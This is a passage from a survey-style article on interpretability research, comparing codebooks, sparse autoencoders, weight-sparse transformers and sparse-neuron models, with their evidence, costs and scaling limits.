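Codebooks on attention heads are therefore no better than attention SAEs at explaining attention patterns. Their main advantage is that they leave no error in the head's output, but this matters only if the codes are interpretable.

### Codes without a consistent meaning

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested this in a different kind of model, an agent called IRIS that learns to predict what will happen in its environment and uses those predictions to choose actions. IRIS encodes each image as a set of codes from a codebook of 512. The researchers trained it on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and collected 127,434 steps from 714 episodes.

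For each selected code, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to make a heatmap of the image regions associated with it. They cut out the highlighted regions and passed them through an image-recognition network. If a code consistently represented one concept, such as water, the network should produce similar vectors for its regions. The researchers measured how close each code's vectors were to their average and compared the result with the same measurement for randomly chosen regions.

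Most codes were barely more consistent than the random regions. A handful seemed to represent grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory, but even these had exceptions. Some pairs of codes were very consistent when they appeared together, so the model may represent some objects with combinations of codes. But the two most closely linked pairs each appeared in only about 0.1% of observations, and all the examples of one pair came from a single episode.

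Eaton and colleagues suggest that training does not push the model to assign one object to one code. The model only has to reconstruct the whole image from the codes together, and each vector already contains information from the whole image before the codebook replaces it with a code.

A serious weakness of the measurements is that Grad-CAM produced empty heatmaps in 90% of cases. The researchers discarded these, leaving 205,231 cases, so they know little about what the codes represented in the discarded ones. The image-recognition network was trained on photographs, so it also may not work well on small pieces of a simple computer game. The researchers did not test what happens when one code replaces another.

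The results don't show that codes in language models are meaningless, since swapping the state codes that Tamkin and colleagues found changed their model's predictions. But the suggested cause applies to language models too. These models are trained to predict well from all the codes together, and a vector at one word can contain information about many other words. A codebook therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful codes, and researchers should compare the codes with a random baseline, as Eaton and colleagues did.

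### Features that come in degrees

Some features are hard to represent with on/off codes. An SAE could represent nesting depth in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit with one feature whose coefficient varies, but a codebook would need different codes for different depths.

Tamkin and colleagues share this concern. They suggest that a model could also represent degrees by activating several codes at the same or nearby positions, and they take the good performance of codebook models as a sign that such solutions work. But a solution that performs well can still be hard to interpret. If strong annoyance appears as one code on each of three neighbouring words, an analyst who looks at only one word will underestimate the annoyance.

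A fixed number of active codes also makes weak signals look strong. The activation (0.003, 0.001) points in the same direction as (3, 1), so it selects the same codes at full size. A head whose activation is near zero must still output $k$ codes. Training could produce very short codes for such cases, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest letting the number of active codes vary with the input.

A small experiment on video gives weak evidence that graded differences are common. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted eight codes to the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model, without changing the model. Videos of different actions mostly shared the same codes but used them in different proportions. The code gave at most 0.117 bits of information about which of two actions a video showed, although a choice among eight codes can carry 3 bits. Liu concludes that the model represents these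 differences by degree. But only five of the eight codes were used, and such a small codebook might merge categories that the model keeps separate.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A description that closely matches a model on ordinary text may not predict what the model does on other inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified the trained models' representations, for example by reducing their dimensions or clustering the vectors, and compared the simplified versions with the originals.

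The simplified versions matched the original models better on familiar kinds of input than on inputs that tested generalization. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly. Other times it did better than the original, so an analyst who trusted it would expect the model to handle cases that it gets wrong.

Clustering resembles a codebook fitted to a finished model. Suppose the clusters come from strings with at most 10 levels of nesting. A string with 15 levels produces activations unlike any in the data, but clustering still assigns each one to an existing cluster. The simplified model may then treat 15 levels as 10, even if the original model can distinguish them.

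SAEs and transcoders face the same risk, because researchers usually check them on text similar to their training data. When a codebook is part of the model, the list of codes describes that component's output exactly on any input, because later layers receive nothing else from it. The risk returns when researchers use the codebook model to explain the original model, or when they label a code based on familiar examples. A code that marks the start of a list in ordinary Python might respond to something else in an unfamiliar programming language.

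### Similar problems with sparse autoencoders

SAEs share several failures with codebooks. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list dead features, duplicate features and features that change with the random seed used in training. They also list splitting, in which a larger SAE may replace a punctuation feature with separate ones for commas and full stops, and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" may stay off for "snake" because a separate snake feature covers it. The first feature's label would then seem correct but have unexpected exceptions.

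Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find one basic set of features. When they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, some supplied information that the smaller SAEs had missed. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split many of them into simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein could be split into parts related to science, Germany and fame. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more specific combinations rather than more basic units. SAE features can still be useful, but which features a researcher finds depends on the dictionary size.

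Another problem is that SAEs can score well even when the transformer or parts of the SAE are random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and found automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common measures.

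One possible reason is that even a transformer with random weights preserves information about which words are in its input. An SAE can therefore find an easily labeled feature for a particular word even though the model has learned nothing. The same could be true of codes for months or for names beginning with B, so readable examples are weak evidence for either method. Interventions such as swapping state codes or the test of "and" and "alongside" are stronger evidence because they show whether the proposed feature affects what a trained model does.

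Codebooks need the same stability checks, but the results would be harder to interpret. If two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, those features are different descriptions of the same activations. Training a codebook model twice from different random codes produces two different models, so each set of codes could describe its own model correctly even if at most one matches the mechanism in the original model.

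## Sparse weights and sparse neurons as alternatives

Sparse attention and codebooks restrict the information that one part of a model passes to another. A designer can also restrict the connections between parts by setting most weights to zero, or limit how many neurons are active at once. The drawing below shows a small network that reads three tokens and has one attention head and an MLP of four neurons. Each neuron reads three channels, each of which is a single number in the residual stream. An x marks something in use, and a dot marks something unused.

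```
                   Ordinary  Sparse     Codebook  Sparse   Sparse
                             attention            weights  neurons

Attention edges    x         x          x         x        x
                   x x       . x        x x       x x      x x
                   x x x     x . .      x x x     x x x    x x x

Read weights,      x x x     x x x      x x x     x . .    x x x
one row for        x x x     x x x      x x x     . . x    x x x
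each neuron        x x x     x x x      x x x     . x .    x x x
                   x x x     x x x      x x x     x . .    x x x

Active neurons     x x x x   x x x x    x x x x   x x x x  . . x .
MLP output         any       any        1 of 5    any      any
```

With sparse weights, tracing the four remaining read weights shows what each neuron can read on any input. With sparse neurons, only one neuron is active here, but the next token may activate another, so all 12 read weights can matter over a whole text. Explaining why the active neuron was chosen also requires explaining why the other three scored lower.

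### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights in each matrix with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.05 would give 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a single step makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights that were kept.

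Each model started dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points inside the blocks, so the results don't come from sparse weights alone. They found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the tradeoff between capability and interpretability.

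To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, a variable that started as a set should be followed by `.add`, and one that started as a string by `+=`. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps some nodes and freezes the rest at their average values. A node is a neuron, one number in a query, key or value, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer.

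Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its edges, meaning the nonzero weights between its nodes, not attention edges. Part of the 16-fold gap in circuit size between sparse and dense models may come from this way of counting. The mask removes nodes but not individual edges, so if ten neurons in a dense circuit each read the same ten channels, all 100 weights count, even if only a few matter. Removing the unimportant ones could narrow the gap, and they agree that removing edges directly would be better. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats weight sparsity as one of the factors that affect claims about circuits, and tests it in models with 25% to 90% of their weights set to zero.

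### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, a "quote detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector for its key and the quote type for its value.
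3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it matches the key at the opening mark.
4. The head copies the quote type to the last position. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value a closing single mark.

This explains both why the head attends to the opening mark and what it reads there, whereas Kissane and colleagues' SAEs explained only what heads pass on.

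The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues think 41 connections are few enough that a researcher could find this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

### A circuit that predicts a mistake

The circuit for nested lists has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. Its counting head has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so every position gets an equal weight. If the bracket signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the head writes

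$$m = \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

A later head uses this number as its query. When the number is small, the head attends to a sink and outputs almost nothing. When it is large, the head attends to other tokens and signals that two brackets should close.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20, so a long nested list looks like a short flat one. With this circuit, the model should therefore close only one bracket at the end of a long nested list. It should also close two brackets after a flat list if an earlier comment contains unmatched brackets.

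Both predictions were correct. The isolated circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability all failed on long lists. The shared failure suggests that the dense models also average, although any other signal that fades with length could cause the same mistake.

The diagram of this circuit simplifies what the model does. Attention in the next layer repeats much of the count and amplifies it, but the researchers removed this duplicate by hand and rescaled the remaining signal to compensate. The circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without data from the task. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple. They only partly understand the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set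 or a string using two heads that match and copy much as an induction head does.

Freezing the removed nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces their values with those from randomly chosen texts, and in early experiments this was much harder for the circuits to pass.

Sparse weights can also make a model rely more on the size of its activations. The researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits often still worked, but at a fixed model size, those from models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse. The results were noisy, but they suggest that some information moved from the pattern of connections into the size of the activations, which the constraint on weights doesn't limit.

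*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether individual weights have a meaning. In sparse models, an automatic procedure found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models. Most such weights in the sparse models still have no description.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

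Weight-sparse models need far more computing power than dense models of similar ability, so developers are unlikely to replace dense models with them. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

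The bridges have to translate accurately, and the two models also have to work when combined. For example, the dense model processes a text up to block $i$, the encoder translates its activation, and the sparse model finishes the computation. Training minimises

$$\text{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\; M^{\text{s}}_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's activation, $f_i$ is the encoder, $M^{\text{s}}_{\ge i}$ is the rest of the sparse model, and $y^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's own prediction. KL measures how far apart the two predictions are. Another term measures this difference when switching from the sparse model to the dense one.

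The researchers used a bridged sparse model to change the behavior of a four-layer dense model. They found a channel in the sparse model for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Their other edit, to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

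These two hand-picked cases show that the bridge can find directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark through the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary and point out that each bridge is effectively an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels. Like an SAE, a bridge can leave part of the dense activation unexplained.

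Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random initializations. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

### The earlier attempt to make neurons compete

Limiting neurons is an older idea. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP with one they called SoLU:

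$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share of the softmax, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

On its own, SoLU reduced performance as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size. However, this rescaling can also restore the spread-out features that SoLU suppressed, so superposition could continue in activations too small to notice.

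The models still looked more interpretable. In a blind comparison, evaluators spent one or two minutes per neuron reading the texts that activated it most. They found a plausible explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones in models with up to 40 layers. But one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" had many unrelated weak activations after LayerNorm. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about their measure, because the texts that activate a neuron most reveal little about what it does when it is weakly active.

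SoLU therefore improved the part of the MLP that the evaluators saw and may have made the rest harder to interpret.

### Eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used exact zeros instead. Their model has five layers and writes children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

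The output is a sum of at most eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, each scaled by the activity of its neuron. This resembles the output of a codebook with $k = 8$, except that a neuron's activity can vary in strength. It is also the form that SAEs and transcoders are meant to recover from ordinary models. During training, the researchers reset neurons that were almost never active, but 3.5% were still dead in the model they studied.

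To measure interpretability, they gave a language model the texts that most activated a neuron and asked it to describe what they had in common. The language model then used the description to guess whether the neuron was active in 20 other examples, half of which were active. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The averages are for 100 neurons from each model:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, similar loss | 0.605 |
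| Ordinary, same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 0.866 |

The ordinary model with the same number of neurons did much worse, so the improvement comes mostly from sparsity rather than width. The test may favor the sparse model somewhat, because strong activations were more likely to be chosen as examples. A vague description may also be enough to separate a rarely active neuron's active examples from unrelated text.

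The researchers looked for circuits by testing which neurons the model needed to predict the next word. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned "eat" a probability of 98%. It retained 96% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were set to zero. The circuit includes neurons for the last few words, one for a hungry character, and others that promote verbs such as "eat".

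They repeated this on 15 more prompts. A median of 12 neurons was enough to retain 95% of the original probability, and one prompt did not reach this level even with 50. The results varied considerably:

| Word to predict | Neurons in the circuit | Probability retained with only the circuit | Probability retained without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
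| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |
| door | 49 | 95% | 2% |

For "mirror", three neurons are sufficient but barely necessary, because other neurons can produce the same prediction. Anyone who read only the small circuit would miss most of the mechanism. The researchers suggest that the model has redundant pathways for such words.

The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. All 40 attention heads are ordinary and keep running during the test, so the 12 neurons are not a complete explanation. In the "eat" example, the circuit doesn't show how information about hunger travels from "hungry" to the end of the sentence. Each circuit explains only one prompt, while Gao and colleagues describe theirs as global, with one circuit covering every example of a task.

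Models trained without a sparsity constraint may already have some sparsity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with SAE features. This weakens the case for retraining a model only to get smaller circuits, but a constraint could still be useful because the neurons in a sparse circuit can be polysemantic.

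### Testing SAEs against a known answer

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in an ordinary model, but the vectors that the Sparse Transformer's neurons add to the residual stream are known, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether post hoc methods recover them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 entries and 8 active, matching the MLP.

For each true vector $v_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $r_j$, then averaged over all $N$ neurons:

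$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE scored 0.465. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in the model's 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24.

The SAE's result is surprising because the conditions suited it so well. Every activation was a sum of a few vectors from a list of 8,192, and the SAE's dictionary was large enough to hold all of them. The SAE reconstructed the activations well, with a normalised error of 0.038, but it mostly used the wrong vectors. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the units a model uses.

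The transcoder had the harder task of predicting the MLP's output from its input, but this seems to have ruled out dictionaries that merely fit the outputs. It also had the advantage of being built like the MLP it imitated. The researchers reduced this advantage by changing the number of active entries and the rule for choosing them, and the transcoder performed better each time. Still, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the better method recovered many vectors only approximately. Ordinary MLPs may not contain a sparse list of vectors, so the transcoder's lead could be different there.

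The researchers also used the same layer to watch neurons become polysemantic. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the small MLP, and each small-MLP neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One small-MLP neuron combined sparse neurons for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this when a network has too few neurons. But the researchers built the sparse layer first, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary models are compressed versions of sparse ones.

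### Does readability require sparsity?

Jeremias Ferrao and colleagues reported in *Self-Ablating Transformers* that a model can become more interpretable while becoming less sparse. They trained small transformers on children's stories with gates that keep only the $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units in each layer. Training minimised the sum of two losses, one with the gates on and one with them off. They then removed the gates, leaving a model with the same structure as an ordinary transformer.

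An automatic search for the circuit behind indirect object identification found 79 edges in the ordinary model and 30 to 70 in the gated ones. An SAE trained on one layer needed 7.2 active features per token for the ordinary model and as few as 4.0 for a gated one. Automatic explanations of neurons scored 0.46 in the one gated model tested, slightly above the ordinary model's 0.41. The gated models predicted text less well, with perplexity 13% to 22% higher. Stricter gates did not always give smaller circuits. When each layer chose its own active units, the circuit had 30 edges with $k = 4$ but 54 with $k = 2$.

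The claim of lower sparsity is based on a rise in the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. This norm measures the total size of the numbers, not how many are zero, so it can be higher for a sparser vector. For example, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L1 norm of 0.4 and no zeros, while (1, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 1 and three zeros. It is also unclear what was measured, because the paper refers to activations in one place and weights in another.

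The experiment by Ferrao and colleagues does little to refute the idea that sparsity makes models easier to read. They imposed sparsity only during training, and their results suggest that some of its benefits can survive when the limit is removed. They attribute the improvement to specialisation, with each part doing a narrower job, rather than to less activity overall. That would fit the toy models of superposition, in which rarely active features still shared neurons. Counting the active neurons per token once the gates are off would show whether the finished models are really less sparse.

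## Whether the models stay readable as they grow

Researchers have tried most of these constraints only on small models:

| Constraint | Largest model examined | What researchers read in it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates on attention edges | 7 billion parameters | Heads and edges used in short test tasks | Draye and colleagues |
| Codebooks | 410 million parameters | Codes for topics and simple text patterns | Tamkin and colleagues |
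| Neurons that suppress one another | 40 layers | Texts that most activate single neurons | Elhage and colleagues |
| Attention values between 0 and 1 | 125 million parameters | Single channels | Oskin |
| Eight active neurons per layer | 5 layers, 21 million MLP weights | Single neurons, circuits for 16 prompts | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for 20 simple coding tasks | Gao and colleagues |
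| Conversion to a program | Small taggers and text classifiers | Python code | Friedman and colleagues |

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a larger weight-sparse language model. Whether any of these methods would work on a much larger model depends on whether the constraint is practical for developers, whether each part keeps a single meaning, whether circuits for hard behaviours stay small enough to follow, and whether computation moves into the unconstrained parts.

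### What the constraints cost

Gates on attention edges are comparatively cheap to add, since two weeks of further training on eight chips were enough for OLMo-7B. Codebooks cost more when the model runs. Tamkin and colleagues measured how many tokens per second their models generated on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip:

| Model | No codebooks | Codebooks, fast search | Codebooks, plain search |
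|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 57.5 | 37.4 | 27.9 |
| 410 million parameters | 14.8 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

Even with the fast search, codebooks made the larger model 51.5% slower, compared with 34.9% for the smaller one.

The larger model probably lost more speed because it runs hundreds of separate searches for every token, which better software could speed up. The amount of arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, because the same number of codes adds proportionally less work to a wider model. A transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights. Its heads' vectors have $d$ numbers in total, so comparing them with $C$ codes per head takes about $Cd$ multiplications, a fraction $C/(12d)$ of the layer's own work. With 10,000 codes and a width of 1,024, that fraction is 81%, and it halves each time the width doubles. But it won't fall if larger models need more codes to cover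 more concepts. The codes also take up memory: with 10,000 for each of its 384 heads, the 410M model has to store about 246 million extra numbers.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for larger models, training a sparse equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute used to train the original.

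Much of this inefficiency comes from the way chips multiply matrices. The fastest circuits on an Nvidia H100 work on solid blocks of numbers and perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other circuits perform about 60 trillion. In a weight-sparse model, the nonzero weights are scattered through each matrix, so each block is mostly zeros. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower circuits. On these figures, skipping them would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found an advantage only below 1%. They argue that special hardware could not close the gap, because the wiring that delivers individual weights takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

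Training saves even less, because it still computes gradients for the zeroed weights and stores running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce these inefficiencies but not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, which the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

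### A scaling law for sparse neurons

Limiting the number of active neurons might be cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of their story-writing model, combining seven MLP widths with five settings for the number of active neurons. They fitted this formula to the final loss:

$$L = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

Here $K$ is the number of active neurons per layer, and $M$ is the width of the MLP as a multiple of the residual stream's 256 dimensions. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by $8^{0.015}$, an increase of about 3.2%. To cancel this, the width has to grow by a factor $r$ for which $r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$:

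$$r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

The extremes of the 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents give factors from 1.9 to 3.0. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible route to large interpretable models. They point out that mixture-of-experts models already make the MLP 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in compute, by dividing it into blocks called experts and running only a few for each token.

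The comparison is too favorable to the sparse model. A mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts before running them, but the sparse model has to compute all of its neurons to find the eight most active, so much of the extra width still adds compute. Korznikov and colleagues also note that the active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic.

The formula is a weak basis for extrapolation. All 35 models used five layers, the same residual width, the same random seed and the same children's stories, so they don't show whether the formula holds for deeper models or harder text. The formula also includes no minimum loss, so it implies that enough width would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, although nobody can predict text perfectly. Even within the tested range, it predicts a loss of 1.441 for the model the researchers studied most closely, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$,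 but the measured loss was 1.466. That error of 0.025 is more than half of the 0.044 change in loss that the formula predicts when the number of active neurons falls from 64 to 8.

Some of the extra width can also go unused. At $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5% at half that width. The formula predicts loss rather than readability, and Korznikov and colleagues measured the interpretability of only one sparse model, so a wider one with equally few active neurons could be easier or harder to read.

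### Whether single parts keep single meanings

The most systematic evidence on single weights comes from an automatic test in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. The test sets one weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python rules that try to describe those places, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299". To score a rule, the test restores the weight only where the rule holds and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

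$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the recovery is 10%. This rule passes because the test requires at least 75% recovery where the rule holds and at most 25% elsewhere. A rule also fails if it covers more than half of the text, since a rule that always holds would give full recovery without explaining anything.

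These are the percentages of nonzero MLP weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

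On the strictest test, sparsity made weights in the model trained on the children's stories more than six times as likely to have a reliable description, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had none. A description covers only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes. Because the two sparse models differ in training data and architecture as well as size, the results don't show whether weights lose their meaning as a model grows.

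When Gao and colleagues enlarged their models and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, it generally became easier to replace each part of a circuit with one that takes only two values, though the results were noisy. For more complex tasks, however, concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions. The researchers give two possible reasons. A little superposition may always be useful to a model, in which case larger models will have it too. Or their models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions, while SAEs often have millions. Widening them that far would take even more compute, and the amount they need is already the main obstacle.

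For codebooks, the only comparison between sizes is discouraging. Tamkin and colleagues could make sense of most codes in a one-layer model, but many in a 24-layer model made no sense to them. Depth may not be the cause, because the smaller model was trained on children's stories and the larger one on Wikipedia, which covers far more subjects.

### Whether circuits stay small enough to follow

Gao and colleagues measured capability by a model's loss on Python code, and interpretability by the average number of edges in the circuits for their 20 tasks. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the matrices larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both capability and interpretability. One reason is that a nonzero weight carries information through its position as well as its value, and a larger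 matrix gives training more positions to choose from, so the same number of weights can express more.

OpenAI's post *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents this improvement as a sign that larger models can be both capable and interpretable. The paper, however, reports that readability was hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and concludes that the method will not produce interpretable frontier models. The two statements are compatible because the improvement came from enlarging the matrices while limiting the number of nonzero weights. A much more capable model would presumably need many more nonzero weights too.

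Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This matters for scaling because developers improve models largely by training them on more text, although Gao and colleagues describe the result only as a general pattern in their experiments.

They suggest, but have not tested, combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. Only some of the weights would then run on each token, which might allow more nonzero weights without more superposition.

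All of these measurements use the same 20 easy tasks, and most of the models had a context of only 256 tokens. Responding to Gao and colleagues' announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles a model uses in important decisions. These would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complex behaviours in capable models would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, because their method describes a model neuron by neuron.

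Explaining one prompt at a time keeps circuits smaller. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which Wu and Barez find sparse and faithful circuits for individual prompts, including complex questions in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues note that the relevant computation can vary substantially between prompts, so an explanation of one answer may not apply to another.

### Automated interpretation of large circuits

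Gao and colleagues think AI systems may have to do most of the interpretation. They suspect that the main obstacle to automating it is a lack of good units to describe, and that sparse circuits could supply them.

The test of single weights is an early trial of this idea, and its results are mixed. In the sparse Python model, 35.3% of weights passed on one sample of new text, but only 15.0% passed reliably over ten samples. Accepting every description after one successful check would therefore mean trusting many that don't hold up. The computation needed would also grow quickly. With 100 candidate rules per weight, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would need a billion rules, and scoring each one means running the model with the weight restored in different places. Researchers could start with the weights that affect the loss most, where the test found more reliable descriptions.

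Labeling the parts of a circuit also doesn't by itself explain the whole. If the circuit has 50,000 connections, someone still has to work out how they combine. A person who can't follow the circuit could check an AI-written summary of it only by testing the summary's predictions, much as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that their bracket-counting model would fail on long lists. These tests would show whether the summary is useful, but they wouldn't make the model itself readable.

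### Work that moves to the unconstrained parts

Gao and colleagues deliberately included a dense table in their sparse models, with one entry for every pair of tokens, to record how often one token follows another. Each entry is easy to understand, and the table keeps common word pairs from using up sparse weights. The table has about 4.2 million entries with their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, but it would have about 2.5 billion with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That is about 20 times the 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2.

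A dense part can also be harder to interpret than a table. The children's-story model used in the test of single weights has a sparse core but a dense output layer. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, this gives a better tradeoff than making everything sparse. Some of that gain may come from computation in the output layer, outside the readable core.

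In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026), who built that model, replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but also found evidence that the circuits may not reflect the model's true computations. This problem is more basic than size, because a circuit that reaches the right answers by a different method from the model's would mislead a researcher even if it were small and easy to read.

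Post hoc tools carry a similar risk. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a small logical network whose true mechanism is known. Suppose a model computes B from A, and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, so it may learn a shortcut from A to C. The output stays the same, but the explanation omits B. If this also happens in language models, it would matter most for hard behaviours, which are likely to involve more steps. It could also affect the attribution graphs that Draye and colleagues built for sparse GPT-2 using cross-layer transcoders.

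### Attention compressed for efficiency

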